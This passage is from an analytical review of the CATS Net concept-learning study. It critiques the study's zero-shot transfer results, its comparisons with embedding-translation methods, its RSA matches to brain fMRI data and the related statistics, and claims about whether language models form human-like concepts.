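| Source of the vector | Pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher network, after translation | CIFAR-100 | 0.729 | 0.078 |
| Word vectors | CIFAR-100 | 0.747 | 0.093 |
| SPOSE49 | THINGS | 0.697 | 0.158 |

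Word vectors did about as well as the teacher's vectors. The difference of 0.018 is only about 1.5 times its standard error if the two sets of runs are independent. So a teacher trained on hundreds of pictures of apples passed on no more usable information than the vector for "apple" contains from the word's use in text. A category-by-category comparison would be more sensitive, but the article doesn't report one. The comparison was also not quite even, because the word-vector network had fitted its weights to the word vectors, while the student used the teacher's vectors translated into its own space.

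In the forerunner, the categories that did well with word vectors were mostly the same ones that did well with a teacher's vectors. Chen and colleagues take this as confirmation that the two kinds of vector share a semantic structure. A simpler explanation is that both experiments use the same pictures and backbone. A category that looks unlike the other 99 will be hard for a network that has never trained on it, whichever kind of vector the network receives.

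The SPOSE49 result is weaker and much more uneven. If the accuracies follow a bell-shaped distribution, about one category in ten fell below 0.5. Some of this unevenness may be noise, since THINGS has only about 14 pictures per category, compared with 600 in CIFAR-100. The result suggests that when people judge which objects are alike, their choices contain enough information about an object's appearance for a network to recognise it more often than it would by guessing. This fits the evidence better than Guo and colleagues' broader conclusion that the design is compatible with "authentic human cognitive processes".

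### The older form of the test

Researchers call this kind of task zero-shot recognition, because the network gets zero pictures of the category in training, and Chen and colleagues make the comparison themselves. A well-known early system is DeViSE, which researchers at Google presented in 2013. It learned a table *M* that converts a picture's features *x* into a point in the space of word vectors, and it scored each category by how well that point matched the category's word vector *w*:

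*w*ᵀ*Mx*

This is the same formula as for the one-layer variant of CATS Net, with *w* in place of the concept vector and *M* in place of *P*. The system can map a picture of a zebra close to the vector for "zebra" even if it trained only on horses, tigers and other animals, because the vector for "zebra" lies among the vectors for those animals. The full CATS Net replaces the single table with several layers of gating, but its information about an unseen category still comes from the position of that category's vector among the others. CATS Net adds to this older work the case in which the vector comes from another network instead of from text.

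A problem found in zero-shot research also applies directly to CATS Net. In 2017 Xian and colleagues pointed out that standard tests counted some categories as unseen even though the image network had already trained on them in ImageNet. This inflated the measured accuracy, so they proposed new tests that left those categories out.

CATS Net has the same problem, because its backbone had already trained on labelled images of oranges, lions and Granny Smith apples. Other CIFAR-100 categories, such as "cloud", "skyscraper" and "woman", have no counterpart in ImageNet-1k. Comparing accuracy on the two groups would show how much the backbone contributes, and would only require regrouping the 100 existing results.

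The field has since moved to a much larger scale. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures with captions. Given only the names of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, it chose the right one for 76 per cent of the photographs, about as often as a ResNet50 trained on the labels. SigLIP, the network from which AligNet started, belongs to the same family. By 2025 and 2026, AI systems that accept pictures could ordinarily recognise an everyday object from its written name. But hundreds of millions of captioned pictures leave out few everyday categories, so few can properly be called "unseen". The small CATS Net experiments at least control which pictures the two modules are trained on, and they could control this for the whole network if the backbone were trained on other categories.

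### Training together or apart

Guo and colleagues present their experiment as an alternative to much of the research on emergent communication, in which artificial agents develop a code while solving a task together. Such agents often train jointly, so the listener's errors are passed back through the message and used to adjust the speaker too. The researchers consider it more biologically plausible that agents form concepts on their own and align them afterwards. They also expect this to reduce the need for repeated joint training, which would help when many agents work together.

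The first part of the argument is reasonable, since people have many concepts before they learn each other's words. The expected saving is untested, because the study includes no jointly trained pair for comparison. The number of translators would also grow quickly if every pair of networks needed new ones. Ten networks that all exchange concepts directly need 90 one-way translators. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues proposed a common code, with one module in each network for translating into the code and another for translating out of it, which makes 20 modules for ten networks. In their experiment, they used the speaker's own vectors as the common code, so they needed only the listener's module.

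Agents can also learn a code together and translate it later. *Learning Translations* (2024) describes an agent that learns to communicate within one community and then joins another with a different code. It learns one function that converts incoming messages into its own code and another for outgoing messages. The two functions need not be inverses, since agents may use different codes in each direction. Unlike the CATS Net translator, the function for incoming messages also uses the agent's current observation, so the same message can be translated differently depending on the situation.

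Shared experience could replace the 99-entry dictionary. In *Emergent Translation in Multi-Agent Communication* (2017), agents learn to translate between human languages by describing pictures to each other, and the listener picks the described picture over one wrong one. In all 15 pairs of languages, translation improved as communication did. *Translating Neuralese* (2017) treats two messages as good translations of each other if they lead the listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. This worked better than a conventional machine-translation method, both at recovering what the messages contained and at helping people and agents work together.

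For CATS Nets, the natural counterpart of a belief is the pattern of "yes" and "no" answers that a vector produces. A researcher could show the teacher and the student the same unlabelled photographs and pair up the vectors that produce a "yes" for nearly the same ones. If one vector in each network produces a "yes" for the same few hundred pictures, the two very likely stand for the same category, and the researcher can match them without knowing that the category is "pear". The networks would still have learned their categories from human labels, but the matching would no longer depend on those labels.

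### Translating without matched pairs

Work on text has gone further by doing without shared examples. Text embeddings are vectors that represent whole sentences or passages, and different embedding models produce incompatible vectors for the same text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method for translating between these vectors. It receives one model's vectors for a million texts and another model's vectors for a million different texts, with no information about which vectors have similar meanings.

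Since the method never sees a correct translation, it has to learn from indirect requirements. Another network learns to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and vec2vec adjusts its translations until that becomes difficult. A vector *x* that goes into the other space and back should also return to its starting point, which keeps the following error small:

‖*F*₂(*F*₁(*x*)) − *x*‖²

Here *F*₁ translates in one direction and *F*₂ in the other. A round trip through both isn't a sufficient test, because a translator that consistently swapped texts about apples with texts about buses would pass it. Translation must therefore also preserve the similarities between texts. Texts about apples must stay close to texts about pears, and swapping apples with buses would separate them.

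Jha and colleagues trained the method on text from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and answers from Wikipedia. The table shows how often the right vector was the closest match to the translation. For Wikipedia text and medical records, the right vector was one of 8,192 candidates, so a random guess would almost never be right.

| Embedding models | Wikipedia text | Tweets | Medical records |
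|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Stella to GTR | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| GTR to E5 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| GTE to Stella | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On Wikipedia text, the vectors of the two models in the last row match just as well without translation, so their perfect result is less impressive than it looks. The results for the other pairs are remarkable on text similar to the training material but much worse on medical records. When those records were translated from GTR to E5, the right record ranked about 1,414th on average, compared with around 4,096th for random order. Training is also unstable, so the researchers ran it from several starting points and kept the best result.

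Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaces this procedure with a much simpler one that finds a single linear map. It groups each model's vectors into clusters and measures how similar the cluster centres are to one another, which gives a table of similarities *S*ᴬ for one model and *S*ᴮ for the other. It then looks for the way of pairing the clusters, *π*, that makes the two tables agree best:

*π** = argmax Σᵢ Σⱼ *S*ᴬᵢⱼ *S*ᴮ_π(i)π(j)

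For example, if both models have clusters for fruit, vehicles and animals, the method pairs the two fruit clusters because they stand in the same relation to the other clusters in both models. It then describes every text by its similarity to each paired cluster centre, matches texts that have similar descriptions, and uses these approximate pairs to fit a map that is close to a pure rotation. Repeating the matching and fitting improves the map. Dar reports that the method equals or beats vec2vec with 60,000 samples instead of 2 million, and that it runs on an ordinary processor.

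The landmark idea could give CATS Nets a translator that needs hardly any training. The 99 shared concepts could serve as landmarks, so that "apple" becomes a list of 99 similarities, high for "pear" and low for "bus". The student would then look for the point in its own space whose similarities best fit that list. This depends on the same concepts being alike in both networks, and a correlation of 0.35 leaves a good deal of disagreement. Translating without the dictionary would be harder still, because each network has only about 100 concepts whose distances could be used to find the right pairing.

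### Do separately trained networks converge?

Both text methods rest on the conjecture that well-trained networks tend towards the same internal arrangement because they all model the same world. Huh and colleagues named it the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024, and Dar traces the idea to similarities that researchers noticed between image networks about a decade earlier. Jha and colleagues propose a stronger version, in which networks with the same kind of input and the same training objective converge so closely that a translation between them can be learned without matched pairs. They consider their results evidence that this holds in practice.

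Guo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the teacher–student experiment, that separately trained concept spaces share a common "lexical-semantic structure". Their evidence is much weaker, because they used 99 known pairs and a large network to find a translation, which shows only that the spaces are related in some learnable way. Without known pairs, a translation can be found only if the distances within the two spaces agree, because the method has no other information to use.

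Text models agree well despite different designs and training data, while CATS Nets agree only loosely even with the same backbone, pictures and labels. The difference in training objectives probably explains much of this. Text models have to place texts with similar meanings close together, but CATS Net's training doesn't require similar concepts to have nearby vectors.

Networks may also agree because they learned from similar data, rather than because they represent the same world. Text models learn from overlapping collections of text, and vec2vec's poor results on medical records suggest that the common structure it finds holds best for the kind of text it trained on. In CATS Net the overlap is nearly complete, because teacher and student receive exactly the same 2,048 features for every picture. Guo and colleagues already have a second backbone, ViT-B/16, so they could pair a ResNet50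 teacher with a ViT-B/16 student. A stricter test would use two backbones trained without labels on different photographs. If an "apple" vector still worked after translation between them, that would suggest the agreement comes from features of apples rather than from shared training data.

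## Does it work like the brain?

A model of human concepts can be compared with brain activity, as well as with people's judgements and use of words. Guo and colleagues report that the concept vectors resemble activity in a visual part of the brain, and that the CA module resembles a set of regions that controls how people use what they know. In their abstract they go further, writing that the gating mechanisms "mirror" those of these regions. The resemblance is probably real for the concept vectors but uncertain for the CA module. Both resemblances are very small, and the experiment could not show whether the brain gates features the way CATS Net does.

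### Naming pictures in a scanner

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly. Active neurons use oxygen, and the extra blood that flows to them over the next few seconds slightly changes the scanner's signal. The scanner records this signal in blocks of tissue called voxels, here about 3 millimetres wide, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. fMRI can therefore show that two objects produce different patterns of activity across a region, but not what any single neuron does.

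The recordings came from an earlier study by Bi and other researchers. Twenty-nine native Mandarin speakers aged 18 to 32 lay in a scanner at Beijing Normal University and named pictures aloud. The pictures showed 95 objects: 32 animals, 35 small artefacts that people can handle, and 28 large artefacts that they can't. Each object had one colour picture on a white background, which appeared for 0.8 seconds in each of six runs. The researchers excluded three volunteers who moved their heads too much, which left 26.

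For each volunteer, the researchers estimated how strongly every voxel responded to each object. The responses across a region form the object's activity pattern, and the distance between two objects is 1 minus the correlation between their patterns. With 95 objects, this gives 4,465 distances per person and region.

To get CATS Net concept vectors for the same objects, the researchers took each of the 30 networks trained on ImageNet-1k, discarded its 1,000 learned vectors and fitted 95 new ones from random starting points. They kept the network's weights frozen, as they do when adding a category to a finished network. Because the result depends on the starting points, they repeated the procedure 100 times for each network and averaged the 100 dissimilarity matrices.

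The set contains only one picture per object, so the researchers apparently fitted each vector to a single picture. Such a vector is closer to a code for that picture than to a concept drawn from many examples. It can still reflect more general knowledge from the frozen modules.

### How close is the match?

The researchers mainly compared CATS Net with the ventral occipitotemporal cortex (VOTC), an area on the underside of the back of the brain that responds to seen objects. They correlated each network's distances with each person's using RSA, as they had when comparing the networks with human judgements, and averaged the results over the 26 people. They also compared the first layer of the CA module with two sets of brain regions, the semantic-control network, which helps people select the knowledge that a task needs, and the multiple-demand network, which becomes more active in difficult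 tasks of many kinds.

| Part of CATS Net | Part of the brain | Average correlation | Noise ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vectors | VOTC | 0.04 | 0.25 | 16% |
| First CA layer | Semantic-control network | 0.02 | 0.24 | 8% |
| First CA layer | Multiple-demand network | 0.01 | 0.27 | 4% |

A correlation of 0.04 is close to zero. If two pairs of objects were chosen at random, the same pair would be more alike in both a network and a person's VOTC about 51 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. But one person's scans are so noisy that even a perfect model would have a low correlation with them. The noise ceiling estimates the highest correlation such a model could reach. A correlation of 0.25 would mean a match only about 58 per cent of the time.

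The usual formula for a ceiling of this kind is

ceiling = √(*R*_person × *R*_network)

where each *R* is a reliability, the share of the variation in a matrix that would recur in a repeat measurement. Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling estimates what the correlation would be without the noise. For VOTC that is 0.16, which means that the concept vectors account for about 2.6 per cent of the repeatable variation in the brain distances (0.16²).

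Counting differences between networks as noise is unusual. A person's matrix varies partly because the scanner is imprecise, but the CATS Nets actually arrange their concepts differently from one another. Treating this variation as noise lowers the ceiling and makes a single network look closer to it.

Another choice has the opposite effect. The researchers measure a network's reliability by its correlation with the average of the other 29, which is higher than its correlation with any one of them. Suppose two networks' matrices typically correlate at 0.25. A network would then correlate with the average of the others at about 0.48, and the researchers' formula would use 0.48 where the standard one uses 0.25. In this example, a single network would reach 11 per cent of a ceiling based only on noise in the brain data and 22 per cent of a ceiling that correctly treated network differences as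 noise, compared with the reported 16 per cent.

In the VOTC, the features of ResNet50, the backbone, score only 0.007, while SPOSE49, the description of objects based on people's odd-one-out choices, scores 0.056. The concept vectors' score is much closer to that of SPOSE49 than to that of the backbone they were built on, which is the most favourable brain result for CATS Net. The comparison is rough, because SPOSE49 covers 89 of the 95 objects and the researchers report no test of the differences.

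### Is it more than appearance?

Guo and colleagues conclude that the concept vectors match VOTC "significantly beyond canonical visual features". They base this on a partial correlation, which removes whatever the network and the brain both share with a third set of distances, in this case those between the ResNet50 features. With *N* for the network, *B* for the brain and *R* for ResNet50, the formula is

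*ρ*_NB·R = (*ρ*_NB − *ρ*_NR *ρ*_RB) / √[(1 − *ρ*_NR²)(1 − *ρ*_RB²)]

The subtraction in the numerator is meant to remove visual similarity, but it has little effect. *ρ*_RB, the match between ResNet50 and VOTC, averages only 0.007, and *ρ*_NR can't exceed 1, so the subtraction lowers the average by at most 0.007. A match that remains after this control could therefore still be largely visual.

ResNet50's features may still contain the information in VOTC despite the low score, because the raw distances count all 2,048 features equally. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, point out that image networks usually match brain responses well only after researchers give the features different weights. Training CATS Net has a similar effect, because the trained vectors depend on the mixtures of features that best separate categories. The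 rise from 0.007 to 0.04 could therefore come from weighting visual features better.

A fairer comparison would use the 1,000 category scores from the ResNet50 layer that CATS Net discards. Those scores also come from mixtures of features that separate categories, but without concept vectors. If the distances between the scores matched VOTC as well as the distances between concept vectors do, the CA module and its 20 numbers would have added nothing to the match.

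The researchers describe the ResNet50 features as low-level, although they come from the network's last stage. These features are averages over the whole picture, so they keep little information about where an edge is. But the VOTC mask extends to the back tip of the brain, which responds to simple properties such as edges and their positions. Also controlling for the objects' outlines, sizes and colours would show whether the concept vectors match VOTC because of such properties.

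The choice of objects also makes some match likely. Of the 4,465 pairs, 2,016 combine an animal with an artefact. VOTC is well known to respond differently to animals and artefacts, so a model that only distinguished animals from artefacts would probably match it too. In a supplementary analysis, Guo and colleagues mapped the match within VOTC for animals, large objects and small objects. This is a suitable way to check whether the match depends on the division between animals and artefacts, but the maps show how consistent the match is across the 30 networks, not how large it is.

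### What the significance tests cover

The VOTC result has a *t*-value of 9.27, which would be extremely unlikely if the true average were zero. This is compatible with a correlation of 0.04 because significance depends on consistency as well as size:

*t* = *m* / (*s* / √*n*)

Here *m* is the average correlation, *s* is the standard deviation of the correlation across networks, and *n* is the number of networks. When *s* is about 0.022 and *n* is 30, even an average of 0.04 is many times its margin of error. Training 300 networks instead of 30 would raise *t* to about 29 without making CATS Net any more like the brain.

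The *n* in this formula counts networks, not people. For each network, the researchers averaged the correlations over the 26 volunteers and then tested whether the 30 averages differed from zero. The test shows that another CATS Net, trained from a new random start, would probably have a similar correlation with the same 26 brains for the same 95 pictures. It doesn't show whether the result would hold for other people or objects.

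VOTC and CATS Net might correlate slightly on these 95 objects by chance, even if they had nothing in common for objects in general. All 30 networks have the same backbone and learned from the same labels, so they would share much of this chance correlation. The test would then be highly significant, even though a new set of objects would give a correlation of about zero.

Schütt and colleagues showed how serious such errors can be. In one simulation, two models matched the brain equally well over 1,000 objects, but each experiment used only a sample of the objects. Tests that allowed for differences between people but not between objects often found a difference between the models where there was none. This happened more often as more people took part, and with 40 people the tests were wrong 60 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5 per cent. Adding people made the results more certain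 for the sampled objects, but not for all 1,000.

That simulation compared two models. Schütt and colleagues found that an ordinary *t*-test across people worked properly for testing one model against zero. Guo and colleagues could therefore average over the 30 networks and test across the 26 volunteers. This would show whether the match holds for people in general, though only for these 95 objects.

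Covering new objects as well takes a bootstrap, which imitates repeating an experiment by drawing new samples from the existing data. A computer draws 26 people at random from the original 26, so that some appear twice and others not at all, does the same with the 95 objects, and recalculates the correlation. Thousands of repetitions show how much the result varies. Measurement noise enters this variation three times, however, so Schütt and colleagues also resample people alone and objects alone and combine the three variances:

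*V* = 2(*V*_people + *V*_objects) − *V*_both

*V*_people and *V*_objects each contain the noise once, so doubling their sum counts it four times. Subtracting *V*_both, which contains it three times, leaves it counted once. In simulations, the method was accurate with at least 20 people and 40 objects. The CATS Net data meet both conditions. The data and software are public, so anyone could run this test.

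The VOTC result would probably pass, since the difference between animals and artefacts appears in most people's VOTC and the networks also learned to separate the two. But passing would only mean beating chance, which Schütt and colleagues call "a low bar", because objects that look very alike tend to produce similar patterns in almost any system that processes pictures. They think it is more informative to compare a model with rival models and with the noise ceiling.

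### Does the gating mirror semantic control?

Semantic control is the ability to select the knowledge relevant to a task, such as a piano's keys when playing it or its weight when carrying it upstairs. The Controlled Semantic Cognition framework, which Lambon Ralph and colleagues reviewed in 2017, separates this ability from the knowledge itself. Some of the evidence comes from patients. People with semantic dementia gradually lose the knowledge, while people with semantic aphasia, which usually follows a stroke, keep it but have trouble selecting what they need.

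In *The neural correlates of semantic control revisited*, Jackson (2021) pooled 87 brain-imaging studies to locate the regions involved. Each study compared a harder use of meaning, such as understanding the less common sense of an ambiguous word, with an easier one. The strongest and largest cluster was in the left inferior frontal gyrus, towards the front of the brain. The others were at the back of the left temporal lobe, in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex on both sides, and in a smaller part of the right inferior frontal gyrus. Guo and colleagues used this network for their test.

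The CA module is reasonably analogous to semantic control, because both emphasize some features and suppress others. But people can attend to different features of the same concept, depending on what they are doing. In CATS Net, the "piano" vector always sets the same gates, and the network has no other input to indicate whether the piano is to be played or carried. The analogy works better if the vector represents the task "look for a piano" instead of the concept of a piano. However, the comparison with VOTC treats the same vector as the concept.

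The volunteers' task wasn't designed to vary semantic control either. They named every picture the same way, whereas the studies in Jackson's analysis were designed to make some uses of meaning harder than others. Most of those studies also used words. *What we mean when we say semantic*, a glossary of the field, notes that researchers know much less about how people control non-verbal knowledge.

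Guo and colleagues did not remove ResNet50's visual features from this comparison. They argue that the semantic-control network regulates access to information and doesn't represent what things look like. If so, removing those features should make little difference, and testing this would have been useful. Without that test, the match could come from visual information, because the CA module works from vectors the researchers fitted to pictures.

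The choice also makes it hard to compare the CA module with the concept vectors. The first CA layer multiplies a concept vector by a table of weights *W*, so before normalisation the squared distance between two objects *a* and *b* in this layer is

|*Wa* − *Wb*|² = (*a* − *b*)ᵀ *W*ᵀ*W* (*a* − *b*)

If *W*ᵀ*W* stretches all directions about equally, this is the distance between the concept vectors on another scale. Training probably makes the stretching uneven, but the layer can't contain any information about an object that isn't in the object's concept vector. So some of the difference between the brain results for the concept vectors and for the CA layer may exist because the researchers removed the visual features from only one of them. Treating both the same way and comparing them with VOTC and the semantic-control network would show how much of the difference this explains.

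### How specific is the match?

The claim that the CA module resembles semantic control specifically, rather than mental effort in general, depends on the difference between 0.02 and 0.01. A paired test of this difference, again across networks, gives *t* = 2.89. Retraining the networks would probably produce a similar difference with the same volunteers and pictures. To show that the difference holds for people in general, the researchers would need to report how many of the 26 volunteers show it and also resample the objects.

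The two networks are different enough for the comparison to make sense. Jackson found only a little overlap between them, mainly in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the back of the inferior temporal gyrus and the rear edge of the inferior frontal gyrus. But *Disentangling the neural correlates of semantic and domain-general control* (Hodgson, Lambon Ralph and Jackson, 2024) points out that earlier comparisons used different kinds of task for each network, so some of the apparent difference might reflect the tasks rather than the presence of meaning.

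RSA scores are also a weak guide to whether two regions do the same thing. *Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain* (2022) describes a simulation of two brain zones that responded to the same stimuli. The researchers varied how similarly the zones responded to the properties that their model captured, and how far the zones shared responses to other properties. The RSA scores stayed flat in both cases. Two regions can therefore have the same score for different reasons, so the scores for the semantic-control and multiple-demand networks don't show which object properties each network responds to.

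Naming pictures aloud could also produce the match. According to Jackson, the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex may help control movement, which would fit its importance in producing speech. If the volunteers found animals harder to name than tools, for example, activity in control regions might differ between animals and tools for that reason. Those regions would then match any model that separates animals from tools. Removing the effects of naming time and word length would test this.

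Guo and colleagues also searched the whole brain. They centred a sphere with a radius of 10 millimetres on each voxel, calculated the distances between the activity patterns inside it, and compared these with the networks' distances. The concept vectors matched VOTC on both sides of the brain. The first CA layer matched the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and the inferior parietal lobe on both sides. On the left, it also matched the inferior frontal gyrus, the lateral occipital complex and the posterior fusiform gyrus.

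The researchers describe this second list as typical of the semantic-control network, but it fits only partly. The inferior frontal gyrus and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex belong to the network. Jackson found only a small part of the fusiform gyrus in it and no parietal regions, although an earlier, smaller analysis did find parietal regions. The posterior middle temporal gyrus, a central part of Jackson's network, is not on the list. The lateral occipital complex responds to the shapes of objects, which also suggests that visual information contributes to the match.

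Such maps also blur neighbouring regions. Chiou, Jefferies and colleagues (2022), in *A middle ground where executive control meets semantics*, found that the semantic-control areas lie between the multiple-demand network and the default-mode network, which is associated with memory and abstract thought. A sphere 20 millimetres across can easily include parts of more than one of these networks, and the researchers then smoothed the results further.

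The Controlled Semantic Cognition framework suggests also looking for concepts in a hub at the front of the temporal lobe, which it proposes combines information from the different senses into general knowledge. The VOTC mask covers only regions further back. Because a concept vector exists apart from any picture, one might expect it to resemble activity in this hub more than activity in a visual area. It makes sense to start with VOTC because the networks' only input is pictures, but the result then provides little evidence about the independence from the senses that Guo and colleagues consider essential to concepts. Every volunteer had also just seen a picture of the object. Scanning people while they listen to the objects' names would test whether the concept vectors also match brain activity without pictures.

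### The networks that agree

The researchers also asked whether CATS Nets that resemble one another are more like the brain. They had used *k*-means clustering to pick out the 14 "high-consensus" networks, which match Binder65 better than the other 16. This method places each dissimilarity matrix in the group whose average is closest to it. The 14 networks also matched VOTC better, by 0.02, so the average matches for the two groups must be roughly 0.05 and 0.03.

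Guo and colleagues call the arrangement of the 14 networks a dominant pattern, though only those 14 of the 30 networks show it. *K*-means always produces the number of groups requested, so the existence of two groups is not a finding. For both comparisons, the article also reports 29 degrees of freedom, a number that sets how large *t* must be to count as significant. A standard two-sample test on groups of 14 and 16 has 28 (14 + 16 − 2). The difference may be a misprint, or the researchers may have used another test. Correcting it would hardly change the *p*-values.

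The researchers take the VOTC result, like the Binder65 one, as a sign of a general principle that artificial and biological systems share. The simpler explanation given earlier for Binder65, that agreeing networks have less in them that is peculiar to each one, applies to VOTC as well. If the peculiar part of a network's distances is unrelated to the brain, then

*r*(network, brain) = *r*(network, shared pattern) × *r*(shared pattern, brain)

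The second factor is the same for every network, so a network closer to the shared pattern always gets a higher score. This is true whether the pattern comes from a general principle or just from the networks' common backbone and labels.

If the formula is the whole explanation, the high-consensus networks should be ahead by about the same ratio on any standard that resembles the shared pattern, even one unrelated to people, such as the distances in another image network. A larger ratio on VOTC and Binder65 than on such a standard would be evidence of something specifically human. Supporting a general principle would also require testing networks with different backbones and training data, because the 30 CATS Nets differ only in their random starting values and the random choices during training.

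### Do matching distances show a shared mechanism?

Even a very high correlation would not prove that two systems work in the same way, as Dujmović and colleagues argued about RSA in 2023. Two systems can have matching distances while responding to different properties, if those properties occur together in the chosen pictures. Suppose VOTC separates living from non-living things, while a network separates curved outlines from straight ones. Most animals are curved and many artefacts have straight edges, so the distances would largely agree. Adding balls and stick insects would expose the difference, but researchers have to choose such objects on purpose.

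Bowers and colleagues argued more broadly against using this kind of evidence to support image networks as models of human vision. They said that scores for predicting brain activity rarely test a specific hypothesis, because the pictures don't vary one property at a time, and that networks with good scores fail to reproduce many results from controlled experiments on vision. Some replies defended the research programme. Golan and colleagues answered that neural networks are a language for expressing many hypotheses, so the failure of some networks helps researchers find better ones. DiCarlo and colleagues argued that any rival theory should also be a working model that takes pictures as input, so that researchers can compare the theories on the same tests.

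*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows in simple networks that similar distances do not always mean similar computations. Each network learned tasks based on two features of its input. Ideally, RSA should find the greatest similarity between networks trained on the same two tasks. In practice, some features dominated the networks' activity, and the scores depended mostly on these. For CATS Net, the broad division between animals and artefacts could similarly dominate the scores and hide finer agreement or disagreement with the brain.

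*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports a related problem, that RSA scores quickly levelled off in a simulation because similarities irrelevant to the task outweighed the relevant ones. It proposes comparing only the information that two systems use for a decision. By this measure, image networks that were more accurate on ImageNet were less like the brain, and category-level RSA gave the same result. So skill at recognising objects is no reason to expect a network to resemble the brain. The method would suit CATS Net, because researchers could compare its "yes" score for an animal, for example, with a decision read out from VOTC, picture by picture.

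*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) mathematically analyzes deep linear networks, which have several layers but only multiply and add. Many settings of the weights give such a network exactly the same outputs, but the RSA scores vary unpredictably between these settings. The scores become stable only under an extra constraint, such as keeping the weights as small as possible, that leaves one possible arrangement of distances. CATS Net isn't linear, but its concept space can also stretch without changing any answer, so two CATS Nets that give the same answers could differ in how well they match VOTC.

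These objections limit the conclusions that RSA can support, but *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) defends it as a tool for exploration. RSA can compare brain scans, behaviour and computer models without matching individual voxels to individual units, and it can detect distinctions that disappear when researchers look only at a region's overall activity. Researchers can then build more specific models and predict what happens when they change something. On this view, the CATS Net results are a reason to do further experiments.

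Guo and colleagues come close to this position in their discussion. They call multiplicative gating a "candidate mechanism" and say the results are consistent with theories in which control regions adjust the processing of features. This claim is much easier to defend than the one in the abstract.

Testing the mechanism would require an experiment in which the picture stays the same and the question changes. Volunteers could look at a lifeboat on a beach and answer "Is there a lifeboat?" in some trials and "Is there a seashore?" in others. If the brain multiplies a feature of strength *x* by a gate that changes from *g*₁ to *g*₂, its response changes by

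*x*(*g*₂ − *g*₁)

The change is large for a feature that is strong in the picture and zero for one that is absent. If the brain instead adds a signal to the features that matter for the question, the change is the same however strong the feature is. Researchers could make the lifeboat fainter from picture to picture and see whether the question's effect in VOTC shrinks too.

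## Are language models unable to form concepts?

Guo and colleagues claim only that language models start from existing words and so don't model how a concept first forms. Xinhua made a much stronger claim, that language models are "incapable of spontaneously generating new concepts" from experience. None of the paper's experiments tests a language model, so they can't support Xinhua's claim.

Nine months earlier, Xinhua had itself reported nearly the opposite in *Multimodal LLMs Can Develop Human-like Object Concept Representations* (2025), writing that such models can "spontaneously develop" human-like concepts of objects. That story covered work by another group at the Institute of Automation.

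The two stories can both be partly right because they are about different things. A system's concepts may resemble people's even if it learned them from text, and a system may learn from pictures without forming a concept that people haven't already named. For both language models and CATS Net, the evidence on resemblance, perception and new concepts supports different conclusions.

### Do their concepts resemble people's?

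The study behind the 2025 story, *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024), used the odd-one-out game that also produced SPOSE49. Two models played it with the 1,854 objects in THINGS. ChatGPT-3.5, which accepted only text, received the names and short descriptions of three objects, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received three pictures. Each model made about 4.7 million choices, as many as people had made. The researchers then described each object by 66 numbers, which they fitted to the choices with the same method as for people.

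| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that the 66 dimensions predict | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Best possible, given inconsistent choices | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects sorted correctly into 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that closely match a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | |
| Dimensions that matter for any one object | 3 to 8 | 2 to 10 | 7 to 13 |

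The top two rows show only that each model chose consistently enough for 66 numbers to summarise its choices. The evidence for resemblance is in the fourth row, where a close match means a correlation above 0.4. With 1,854 objects, the highest of 66 chance correlations would be only about 0.06, so chance can't explain the matches. The matches that Guo and colleagues highlighted between CATS Net and SPOSE49 were weaker on average, but this comparison favours the language models because Du and colleagues' method is designed to produce dimensions that people can name.

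The models differed from people mostly on visual dimensions. People's choices produced separate dimensions for white, red and black, but neither model's choices did. The models made finer distinctions elsewhere, such as separate dimensions for vegetables and frozen treats, where people had broader food dimensions. Given the same three objects, a person might choose by redness and ChatGPT-3.5 by whether something is protective.

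Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain scans of people looking at natural scenes. In an RSA across the brain, ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions scored about 60 per cent as high as the human ones, and Gemini's about 85 per cent. The nearest equivalent for CATS Net is its score in VOTC, which is about 70 per cent of SPOSE49's. The pictures, brain areas and analyses all differ, so these percentages can't be used to rank the systems, but they give no reason to think that CATS Net is closer to the brain than a language model is.

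How researchers measure a model's concepts can matter as much as which model they test. Du and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL, an open model that accepts pictures, on 48 objects. Similarities inferred from its odd-one-out choices correlated with people's at 0.70, but distances between its internal picture features correlated at only 0.42. Those features come from the model's visual branch, which plays roughly the same role as CATS Net's backbone. Much of the resemblance to people therefore seems to arise later, where the model combines pictures with what it has learned from text. CATS Net has no such stage, and all the comparisons between it and people use internal distances.

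Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, looked at finer detail and found a weaker resemblance. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category (a robin, for example, is a very typical bird). They grouped the items by their vectors in more than 40 language models and compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, a small older model, scored 0.60, equal to or better than models a hundred times its size.

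Most models' vectors, however, reflected typicality poorly. If a model's vectors reflect typicality, "robin" should lie closer to "bird" than less typical birds do. For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2.

Shani and colleagues explain the difference as a trade between compression and detail. They score a set of categories by

*L* = *I* + *β* · *D*

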